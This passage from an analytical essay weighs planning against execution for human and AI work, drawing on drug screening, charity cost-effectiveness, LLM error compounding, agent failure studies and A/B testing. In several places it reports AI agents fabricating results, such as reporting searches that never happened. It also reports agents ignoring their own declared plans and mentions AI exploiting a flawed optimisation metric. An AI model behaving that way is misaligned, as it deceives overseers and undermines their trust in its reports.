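| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 35% |

When the correlation is low, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, so a bigger search mainly turns up bigger errors. In smaller searches, testing more candidates can help more than raising the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 candidates per pick, about 13% of the picks are good. Raising the correlation to 0.6 increases that to 19%, but testing 1,000 candidates per pick increases it to 23%. The finding that quality beats quantity therefore applies to searches that are already large, as drug screening usually is.

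Several mediocre tests don't make up for the lack of one good test either. Scannell and Bosley considered a case where a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With one test that correlates 0.9 with the truth, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. It has to screen 33 with two tests at 0.7 and 70 with three tests at 0.6, and more of its picks turn out to be bad. A second test can even lower the share of good picks if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the truth. The same would apply to a plan reviewer who shares the planner's blind spots.

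#### Did worse judgement cancel out better laboratories?

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug research became so expensive while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

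They suggest the predictive validity of the tests fell. A good test leads to good drugs, which leave little reason to look for more. For example, once researchers had found effective stomach acid drugs, they had no further use for the tests that led to them. Poor tests stay in use because the disease remains uncured. Companies also switched to tests on single proteins, which are fast and cheap but often worse at predicting what happens in a patient. In the University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass*, Scannell compares this to looking for a small island in a speedboat with an ever faster engine and an ever less reliable compass.

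Scannell also gives a rule of thumb there: if a test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one useful drug per 100 compounds, a test at 0.8 needs 1,000 compounds, one at 0.7 needs 10,000, and so on. This is too simple, because the effect of a 0.1 drop depends on how rare good candidates are and how large the search already is.

Running the screens is execution, and deciding which screens to trust is planning. If the explanation is right, companies improved execution by several orders of magnitude but lost the benefit through worse planning.

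The model shows only that the explanation is possible. Higher approval standards also make good candidates rarer, and cheap older drugs make new ones less valuable. Antibiotics provide some evidence for the explanation. In a 2022 follow-up, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues point out that tests of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against single bacterial proteins in the late 1990s and early 2000s. However, the chemists of 1930 were also the first to look, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the test.

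Cancer research is a clearer case of misjudgement. For decades, researchers tested drugs on fast-growing cancer cells. The drugs they found worked well against a few fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but were of limited use against most others. Screening more compounds on the same cells would have repeated the mistake, because the tests consistently favoured drugs that work against fast-growing cancers.

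The best evidence that planners can foresee some successes comes from genetics. Scannell and colleagues cite research showing that projects are roughly twice as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links the drug's target to the disease. But every company can look this up, and many now pursue the same targets. Public information like this helps both human and AI planners, so it raises the value of planning without necessarily widening the planner gap.

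Scannell and colleagues define "decision tools" to include laboratory tests, an experienced scientist's gut feeling, a management committee and an AI system. All of them score candidates, so all have a predictive validity. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the correlation of a company's whole selection process from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters its first human trial. They limit the argument to early research, where fewer than about 10% of candidates are good enough.

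Hardly anyone can measure these correlations, because companies don't test rejected candidates in people and so never learn how many would have worked. Scannell and colleagues also note that reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes a sample of hundreds. A company may therefore have to decide without good evidence whether an AI picks drug targets better than its chief scientist, even though the difference could matter more than anything its laboratories do.

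### Health programmes and the effect of measurement error

Health charities face a similar choice. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compares 108 health programmes for poorer countries by how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they prevent per $1,000. DALYs count years lost to early death plus years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. The estimates range from 0.02 to 300, with a median of 5. If a donor had split its money equally among the programmes, the best fifth would have produced about 80% of the benefit.

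The pattern also holds outside health in poor countries. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) compiled similar data on British public health, American social policy, schooling and climate change. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of programmes looked roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean, and 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median. Among about 370 American social programmes, 19% appeared to do more harm than good.

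Unlike the bell curve in the selection model, these distributions have a long upper tail, which makes good judgement more valuable. Suppose the logarithm of value follows a normal distribution, with each standard deviation multiplying the value by 2.7. If the planner's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of value, the best-looking of 100 options is worth about 3.2 times the average option. With a correlation of 0.7, it is worth about 4.7 times the average.

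Measurement error makes the spread look wider than it is. If each estimate is the true value plus an independent error, the spread of the estimates is $\sigma/\rho$, because the variances add. The best-looking option appears to beat the average by $\sigma \times m(n)/\rho$ but really beats it by $\rho \times \sigma \times m(n)$, so the real share of the apparent advantage is $\rho^2$. That share is 81% at a correlation of 0.9 and 25% at 0.5.

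For values with a long tail, the same correction applies to the logarithm, so it shrinks high estimates much more. A programme that looks 100 times as good as a typical one is probably around 42 times as good if the estimates have a 0.9 correlation with the truth, but only around 3 times as good if the correlation is 0.5. 80,000 Hours reports roughly similar results using a method from the researcher Greg Lewis. It finds that the apparent effectiveness of the top programmes falls by about half at a correlation of 0.9 and by a factor of 50 at 0.5.

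The data Ord used put insecticide-treated bednets, for example, at 90 DALYs per $1,000. After more than a decade of scrutiny by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the estimate had fallen to about 6. Some of the fall happened because charities had already taken the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of it came from errors in the original figure. GiveWell still ranked a bednet charity among its best options in 2022, so the early estimates helped donors choose well even though they were much too high.

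After these corrections, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programmes are really 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. It also guesses that, once donors exclude obviously incompetent charities, good and less good execution of the same programme differ by only about a factor of two. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that charity work is often planning-bound. Ord similarly points out that even if the best programme were ten times worse than it looks and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

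Some of this variation is easy to foresee. People in Burkina Faso die of malaria at about five times the rate in Kenya and 50 times the rate in India, and the benefit of a bednet is proportional to the risk of infection. A planner who looks up malaria rates before deciding where to send nets gains a large advantage without much skill. As with genetic evidence for drugs, an AI planner would add little here, because the human can look up the same numbers.

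### What if the differences are luck?

A wide spread of results does not prove that planning matters. 80,000 Hours gives the example of 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket. One ticket turns out to be worth a fortune and the rest nothing, but all were equally good buys beforehand. In the selection formula, $\sigma$ is huge and $\rho$ is zero for everyone, so even the best planner gains nothing.

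The useful quantity is the foreseeable spread, $\rho \times \sigma$. It has a ceiling because even a perfect planner can use only the information available when the choice is made. If that information allows a correlation of at most 0.3 and the human planner already reaches 0.25, an AI planner can add no more than $0.05 \times \sigma \times m(n)$. The ceiling may be low in fields such as business or military strategy, where long-range predictions often fail.

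The spread is certainly wide in science, and luck may account for a lot of it. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) analysed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, measuring each paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

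Their model splits the impact of a paper into two factors:

$$\text{impact} = Q_i \times p$$

$Q_i$ is specific to each scientist and stays roughly constant over a career. For each paper, the model draws a project factor $p$ at random from a distribution that is the same for all scientists. Sinatra and colleagues describe $p$ as the luck component. They estimated the variance of $\log p$ at 0.93 and that of $\log Q$ at 0.21, with no correlation between the two.

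The project factor therefore accounts for about 82% of the variance and the scientist for 18%. A scientist whose $Q$ is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, while a project one standard deviation above average gets about 2.6 times as many. If $p$ really is luck, choosing between projects is mostly a matter of chance, and an AI that took over the choice would gain very little.

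But the model leaves open whether anyone could have predicted $p$. In the model, "luck" is whatever varies from one paper to the next, including differences the scientist knew about all along. Most researchers write some papers they expect to be minor, perhaps to give a student a manageable first project, and these would count as bad luck. Any lasting advantage is counted in $Q$, so a physicist who consistently picks better problems than others would have a high $Q$ and an ordinary distribution of $p$. The zero correlation between $Q$ and $p$ is therefore not evidence that skilled scientists are no better than others at choosing problems.

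Even a weak ability to predict $p$ would raise citations substantially. Suppose a planner could predict the logarithm of $p$ with a correlation of only 0.3, and unwritten projects vary as much as published ones. By the selection formula, picking the best-looking of ten projects would raise the expected logarithm by $0.3 \times 0.96 \times 1.54 = 0.45$, or about 56% more citations for a typical paper. That is roughly the advantage of being one standard deviation better as a scientist. So the large variance of $p$ could make planning either hopeless or the best place to look for gains, depending on how well planners can predict $p$, which Sinatra and colleagues did not measure.

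Luck's share can also be lower than 82%. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to 28 fields of film, music, books and science, and attributed only about 51% to 56% of the variance to luck. They add that $p$ "could contain more information than just randomness". *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the model mainly captures differences between scientists, not how impact changes within a career, which is what someone deciding what to work on next needs to know.

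Citations are a doubtful measure of value in any case. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, reproduced much of the pattern with a simulation in which nobody has any talent. The simulated scientists copy citations from other papers, favouring authors who are already highly cited, so a few authors collect several highly cited papers each through chance and reputation alone. Simkin also found that only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. The winners were still far more likely than other mathematicians to be on the list, so citations are not pure noise.

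Publication records contain only the results of projects that scientists chose and finished, so researchers can't use them to measure how much of $p$ a planner could have foreseen. To measure that, they have to ask planners to choose before the results are known and then run the experiments, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for AI research.

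## Carrying out a long plan without error

In other work the right steps are obvious, and the difficulty is completing all of them without a mistake. When a company moves its payroll to a new system, for example, every salary, tax code and bank account clearly has to be transferred, but one wrong digit can mean that somebody doesn't get paid. Work like this is execution-bound, because more careful work can improve the result far more than better planning can.

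### How small error rates add up

Suppose a worker gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the job. A job of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. The length $H$ that the worker completes half the time follows from setting this equal to 0.5:

$$p^H = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 500 steps |
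|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 95% |

A worker who makes a tenth as many errors can handle a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a five-step job, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from 95% to 99.5%, a barely noticeable gain. On a 500-step job, the same improvement raises it from under 1% to about 61%. A planner can also help by finding a shorter route, but at 99% accuracy, halving the 500 steps raises the chance of success only to 8%.

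The formula underestimates the chance of success when people notice mistakes and fix them, and overestimates it when workers become less accurate as the job goes on, which turned out to be a problem for language models.

### Testing execution on its own

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that a model could fail only through bad execution. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers, add them to a running total and report the new total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and the words named in each turn supplied the plan.

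In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but larger models completed more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

A constant error rate would not produce this pattern, and measured accuracy on each turn did fall as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length caused some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect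 of length. But models of all sizes, including the largest, did worse when the history contained more errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

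Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, did not have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Telling a model to check its previous totals worked less well, because the checks took up space and contained mistakes.

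Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, these counts would correspond to about one error in 540 steps for Gemini, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 9,800 for GPT-5, differences too small to detect in a ten-step test.

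Any agent that can write code would use a short program to add up a list of numbers. Real projects also let workers correct mistakes, which the scoring did not allow for. Sinha and colleagues therefore went through descriptions of failed runs on more realistic tasks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. The figures are rough because deciding whether an agent repeated an earlier mistake takes some judgement.

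### Where current models stand

The step counts are from 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026, which can probably complete many more steps. The follow-ups mostly use smaller models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) uses the same Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that accuracy falls steadily as arithmetic procedures get longer, but it doesn't test the commercial frontier models.

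Good engineering can remove most of a model's execution errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, in just over a million moves. A separate agent handled each move. The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded any response that showed signs of trouble.

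A calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its attempts are independent, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the system waits until one answer leads by $k$ votes, the probability that the wrong answer wins is about $(1/99)^k$. With a lead of three votes, the system makes about one error in a million moves and has a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

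Voting helps much less if the attempts share the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues found that it barely improved a smaller model on the running total, perhaps because every attempt continued from the same history. *LEAD* (2026) likewise concludes that reliable execution comes mainly from deliberately isolating the steps, not just from shortening the text a model reads.

Dividing work into small, separate tasks makes AI workers easier to oversee and can also make them more reliable, so directing AI this way may improve the results of execution-bound work. But the rules of the Towers of Hanoi determine every move, and few projects have all their steps set out in advance.

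Hiding past errors from a worker can also backfire. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by showing the model only its most recent turns. But in a real project, an error usually survives outside the conversation, for example in a file or a customer's account. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that removing such an error from the agent's history makes things worse.

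Extra reasoning seems to help planning less than execution. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how accurately models chose between directions at a fork in a long task. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2.

### Why better workers make a good plan more valuable

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this kind of work, in which a mistake in any one task can spoil the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction.

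Kremer defines a worker's quality $q$ as the share of its maximum value that the product is expected to keep once the worker has done the task. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a worker who always leaves it worth 95% of what it could be. With $n$ tasks, and leaving out capital, expected output is

$$nB \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where $B$ is output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. If all the workers are equally good, the product of the qualities is $q^n$, the same as in the compounding formula. A firm can't make up for low quality with numbers, because two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one.

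Since the workers' qualities multiply, improving one worker raises output more when the others are good. Kremer uses this to explain why skilled people tend to work together and why secretaries earn more at major law firms than at local ones.

The same reasoning applies to a plan. Suppose a job has 50 steps. An ordinary plan is worth 100 points if carried out perfectly, and a better plan is worth 150. The table multiplies each value by the chance of getting all 50 steps right.

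| Accuracy per step | Ordinary plan | Better plan | Gain from the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36.4 | 54.6 | 18.2 |
| 99.8% | 90.5 | 135.7 | 45.2 |
| 99.98% | 99.0 | 148.5 | 49.5 |

Going from the first row to the second, better execution adds 54 points to the ordinary plan and 81 to the better one, while the better plan adds only 18 or 45, so the job is execution-bound. From the second row to the third, better execution adds only 9 or 13 points and the better plan adds 45 or 50, so the same job has become planning-bound. The chance of success can't exceed 100%, so once workers are reliable, making them more reliable adds little. As in the laboratory example, a weak human planner does more harm as the workers improve, though here the choice of planner hardly mattered at first.

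Two things could weaken this effect. A strong worker can sometimes make up for a bad plan, as happened with one pair of commercial models fixing software in the swap tests. Planners may also respond to better workers by attempting longer jobs. Kremer's model predicts that more skilled workers will use more complex technologies, which involve more tasks. At 99.98% accuracy per step, a job of 5,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time, about as often as a job of 50 steps at 98%. Execution could therefore remain the limit as long as people keep attempting more ambitious jobs.

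Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can spot a spoiled item and stop working on it. The best workers should then do the last stage, because a late mistake destroys more valuable material. Rembrandt let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. This argument doesn't show that the planner, who comes first, needs the least skill, because a bad goal is often much harder to spot than a spoiled canvas.

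### Sorting failures into planning and execution

Several studies from 2026 classify the errors in records of failed runs to find where AI agents are weakest. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks of increasing length. An AI judge sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories and agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40.

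| Setting | Failed runs | Planning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |
| Database queries | 53 | 79.3% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% |
| Operating-system commands | 1,282 | 36.7% |

In operating-system tasks, 25.9% of failures involved misunderstood instructions, 17.3% trouble with the environment and 15.1% limited memory. The shares also depended on the model. GPT-5 mini's failures on these tasks were mostly planning errors (57.7%), while Claude's most often involved the environment (44.3%).

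The planning category in these numbers is very broad, so they don't establish that planning is the main weakness of AI agents. It includes wrong actions chosen under a suitable plan, such as a mistyped command or a wrong setting, which would usually count as execution errors. The 94.9% in the robot task reflects the set-up more than it reflects robots, because the agent wrote a complete list of movements for a simulator to carry out and could get little wrong except the list.

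*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to follow plans they wrote themselves. The agents wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. On three benchmarks, covering household tasks, websites and software fixes, about 22% to 45% of runs completed the planned steps in order, and one model's rate on software fixes was 12%. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but at most 21% of those with six or seven. These percentages are approximate, because even human annotators often disagreed about whether an agent had followed its plan.

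A plan adds little if the worker ignores it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate on the household tasks was 44% without a plan and 48% with one. Oota and colleagues then replaced the general-purpose executor with ones built around particular types of plan. The best reached 92%, but it had an unfair advantage because it tried several plans and kept the most promising attempt. Another, which divided the task into subgoals and handed them to separate workers, reached 84% without that advantage.

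An AI judge's scores for the plans had almost no relation to success, and the correlation on individual tasks never exceeded 0.18. However, most kinds of plan averaged between 2.4 and 2.8 on a scale that ended at 3, so the scores may have varied too little to show a correlation. The new executors also did some planning by dividing tasks and revising steps, so the gain from 48% to 84% is not purely a gain in execution.

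*KellyBench* (2026), in which models try to beat a market over a season, reports similar failures. Models often described promising strategies but didn't check whether their code carried them out. Human-directed AI depends on workers following the plan they receive, so such failures would undermine both the quality of the work and the oversight.

#### One set of failures, three answers

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a November study of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. An AI model read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. Half of these faults appeared in the first 18% of the run.

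The share of planning failures in these 95 runs could be 25%, 42% or 59%, depending on the definition. Sorted by stage, 24 faults (25%) arose while an agent was deliberating and 34 (36%) while it was carrying out an action. Sorted by type, 40 (42%) were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 25 (26%) were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search that never happened. In 56 runs (59%), the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so retrying from an earlier state would have repeated it.

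Finding the first error is also difficult, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that AI judges get worse at it as runs get longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their results with human labels for 88 of the runs. The results and labels were within one step of each other in 59% of cases.

### Why a count of errors doesn't measure lost value

Even a perfect count of planning and execution errors would not show whether a better planner or a better worker would improve the result more, because a count gives every error the same weight. Suppose a team makes 80 execution errors that each take an hour to fix and 20 planning errors that each waste a 40-hour week. Execution accounts for 80% of the errors but only 9% of the lost time.

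The gap between two models can look much larger when their plans are marked right or wrong than when they are graded for partial correctness. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 19.5% of the complete plans from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were fully correct. But their average grade was 0.62 out of 1, so many of the wrong plans were partly right. GPT-5 wrote a correct plan in 74.5% of cases, with an average grade of 0.91.

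Fixing an error also doesn't always save the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a second, independent fault contributed to 34 of the 95 failures they studied. Counting only the first fault would overstate the benefit of preventing it.

The biggest omission from the failure studies is value lost without any error. If a team flawlessly builds a product worth 10 points when it could have built one worth 50, no record will contain a failure. As in the swap tests, someone else had chosen the agents' tasks. The failure studies can help engineers decide what to repair, but measuring the value of a better planner still requires a swap test.

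### Better routines in Indian textile plants

A randomised trial of 17 large textile firms around Mumbai shows how much a human organisation can gain from better execution. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, the factory floors were often dirty and disorganised, and many stores of yarn and spare parts had no formal system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that checking and mending the cloth took up 19% of the workforce on average. Unlike a mistake in the compounding formula, a weaving mistake rarely ruins everything, but somebody has to repair it.

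The researchers gave randomly chosen plants free advice from an international consulting firm and used the remaining plants as controls. The work began with a diagnosis of how the plants were run, followed by four months of consulting (Bloom's policy brief, 2011). In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and colleagues (2013) found that adopting the recommended practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year through better quality, higher efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the firms that received the help had also opened more plants.

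Whether better routines in a cotton mill count as execution or planning depends on whose role is being considered. For an owner who has decided to make cotton cloth, they are better execution of the same plan, but for the plant manager, deciding to record every defect and trace its cause is planning.

The trial shows that a firm can gain a lot without changing its goals. It doesn't show that the plants were execution-bound, because no group received a better business strategy. An AI system could propose such routines while the owners still decided what to make and whom to sell it to, so humans would give up little control. The new plants also fit Kremer's model, since expanding is a better plan when a firm's factories run well, but the firms may have expanded simply because they had more money.

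## How soon a wrong goal is noticed, and what the wait costs

A planner who often picks wrong goals does little harm if someone notices each mistake within hours. Suppose a wrong goal loses $c$ per day, somebody notices it after $T$ days, and it does damage worth $K$ that nobody can undo. The mistake then costs

$$L = cT + K$$

If a product manager asks an AI agent to export reports as spreadsheets when the customers wanted PDFs, a customer might complain the same afternoon and the agent would start again. The mistake wastes about four hours of an AI worker's time, so $K$ is close to zero. A drug company, by contrast, might target a protein with no effect on the disease and spend $20 million a year on it for six years before a large trial reveals the mistake. The company would lose $120 million, and the patients in the trials would lose time they can't get back.

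If a human picks a wrong goal 20% of the time and an AI 10%, letting the AI choose saves an average of 24 minutes of AI work per software task and at least $12 million per drug target. The AI's advantage is the same in both cases, but the plan matters far more when feedback is slow.

Mistakes in higher-level decisions tend to take longer to notice. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) book on online experiments, describes Microsoft's attempt to integrate its search engine Bing with Facebook and Twitter. Microsoft could test a single feature in a week or two. But a failed feature might only mean that the feature was bad, so Microsoft spent about two years and more than $25 million before giving up the strategy.

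People can't always tell from a failure which goal was wrong, either. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

Failing to pursue a good goal may be the mistake that takes longest to notice, because nothing breaks. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested a longer headline for advertisements. The idea was given low priority and sat unused for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, so the wait cost roughly $50 million.

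### Trials instead of foresight

In the selection model above, a planner whose estimates correlate at 0.5 with the truth, choosing from 100 options, beats the average option by 1.25σ. A planner with no judgement can beat the average by 1.54σ by trying ten options at random, measuring each accurately and keeping the best. If all 100 options can be tried and measured accurately, the gain is 2.51σ whoever does the planning, and an AI planner could improve the result only by thinking of better options.

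Internet companies come close to this with A/B tests, which randomly show some users a new version of a product and others the old one, then compare how the two groups behave. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 of them a year.

Most of the ideas fail. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, compiled estimates of the share of tested ideas that improved the measure they were meant to improve:

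| Company or product | Share of ideas that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

These figures are rough, since companies count success differently. They also don't prove that the planners were bad, because a heavily optimised product has few easy improvements left, and a good idea can fail a test if it is poorly built.

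A small contest described in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) gives more direct evidence about foresight. Before a test of six designs for a house-search box, 21 people guessed which design would win. Three were right, about as many as random guessing would produce. The choice mattered, because the winning design raised referral revenue by almost 10%.

Trials also limit the damage from bad ideas. A Microsoft team expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day from extra offers on the MSN home page. The company showed the offers to 5% of American users for 12 days, and those users clicked slightly less on the rest of the page. The lost clicks were worth more than the expected advertising revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea. Showing the offers to everyone for a year would have cost about 600 times as much as the trial.

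Keeping a human planner is less of a disadvantage when trials are quick and easy to run. If an AI's ideas succeeded 30% of the time and a person's 10%, the person would need three times as many tests for each success. The extra tests matter little when each one takes a week and AI workers build the variants.

Some decisions can't be tested this way. Kohavi, Tang and Xu point out that a company can't both make an acquisition and not make it to compare the results. New hardware takes too long to manufacture, and some medical experiments would be unethical or illegal. A test also needs thousands of users and an agreed measure of success, which somebody has to choose. Revenue alone would be a bad measure for Bing because it would favour covering the page with advertisements, so the company weighs it against signs of user satisfaction. People could keep choosing the measure and let AI systems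 propose and test the variants, although an AI that optimises a flawed measure through thousands of tests will probably exploit its flaws.

### Many small tests or a few large ones?

Even Bing doesn't have enough users to test every idea precisely, because most ideas have tiny effects. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies how a company should divide its users among tests. The answer depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from a few unpredictable successes.

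*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose ideas with an extreme value $\delta$ become rarer in proportion to $\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a fatter tail, with more huge successes. A test on $n$ users has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ measures how much individual users vary.

If the company adopts only ideas that look at least five standard errors better than average, it will almost certainly catch every idea that really is seven standard errors better. The value of a test is then roughly

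$$f(n) \propto \int_{7s/\sqrt{n}}^{\infty} \delta \times \delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\, d\delta \;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$$

When $\alpha$ is below 3, the exponent is below 1 and each extra user adds less than the one before, so the company should spread its users over many ideas. With $\alpha = 2$, the value grows with the square root of $n$, so dividing the users of one test among four ideas halves the value of each test but doubles the total. With $\alpha = 5$, the value grows with the square of $n$, so the same division cuts the total to a quarter, and the company should concentrate on a few ideas. The formula applies only to fairly small tests. In very large ones, extra users add little however heavy or light the tail is, because they only help judge ideas that make almost no difference.

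In a draft paper, Azevedo and colleagues estimate from about 1,500 Bing experiments that the tail exponent $\alpha$ was between 1 and 2, an extremely fat tail. They conclude that the average test was unnecessarily large. Bing could run 20% more tests if it stopped screening ideas beforehand, which suggests that the screening was less useful than the extra tests would be. They warn against applying the result to newer products or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes.

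"Small" is relative here, since the average Bing test had about 20 million users. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues re-examined a published test of only 919 visits in which rounded buttons seemed to raise clicks by 55%. They ran three new tests with about two to three million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

False successes like this are common when tests are small and good ideas are rare. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that if 10% of ideas work and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, 22% of the apparent successes are false. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the share rises to 53%.

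This is compatible with running many small tests, as long as the company requires a wider margin, in standard errors, from smaller tests. The 55% result was only about two standard errors from zero, well short of the five that the rule requires. A company that follows such a rule will miss most modest improvements, which is worthwhile only if a few huge successes account for most of the value.

### When an AI agent takes a wrong first step

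AI agents also differ in how well they recover from their own bad choices. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, the agent moves from the film to the director and then to the town. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, which removed most other sources of difficulty.

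An agent that always took the most promising next step made its first mistake after 1.6 steps on average and recovered from 5.4% of first mistakes. When the agent instead simulated possible continuations before each step, usually three steps deep, it made its first mistake after 3.2 steps on average and recovered from 29.7% of first mistakes.

The researchers also built traps, which were first steps that looked attractive but led to a bad part of the graph. The short-sighted agent took 55.6% of them, and the agent that looked ahead took 17.8%. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when forced into a trap.

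The study used fairly old models (versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o), so current agents may recover more often. It mostly covers fact-finding with a known set of possible moves. In a simulated household, looking ahead raised the success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search, so good training can apparently provide much of the same foresight.

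*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared planning one step at a time and checking every result with writing a complete plan first and revising it only when a step failed. The test used about 3,000 questions that required looking up and combining facts from databases or Wikipedia. With four models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, step-by-step planning had no consistent advantage in accuracy, and planning everything first typically used a third to half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

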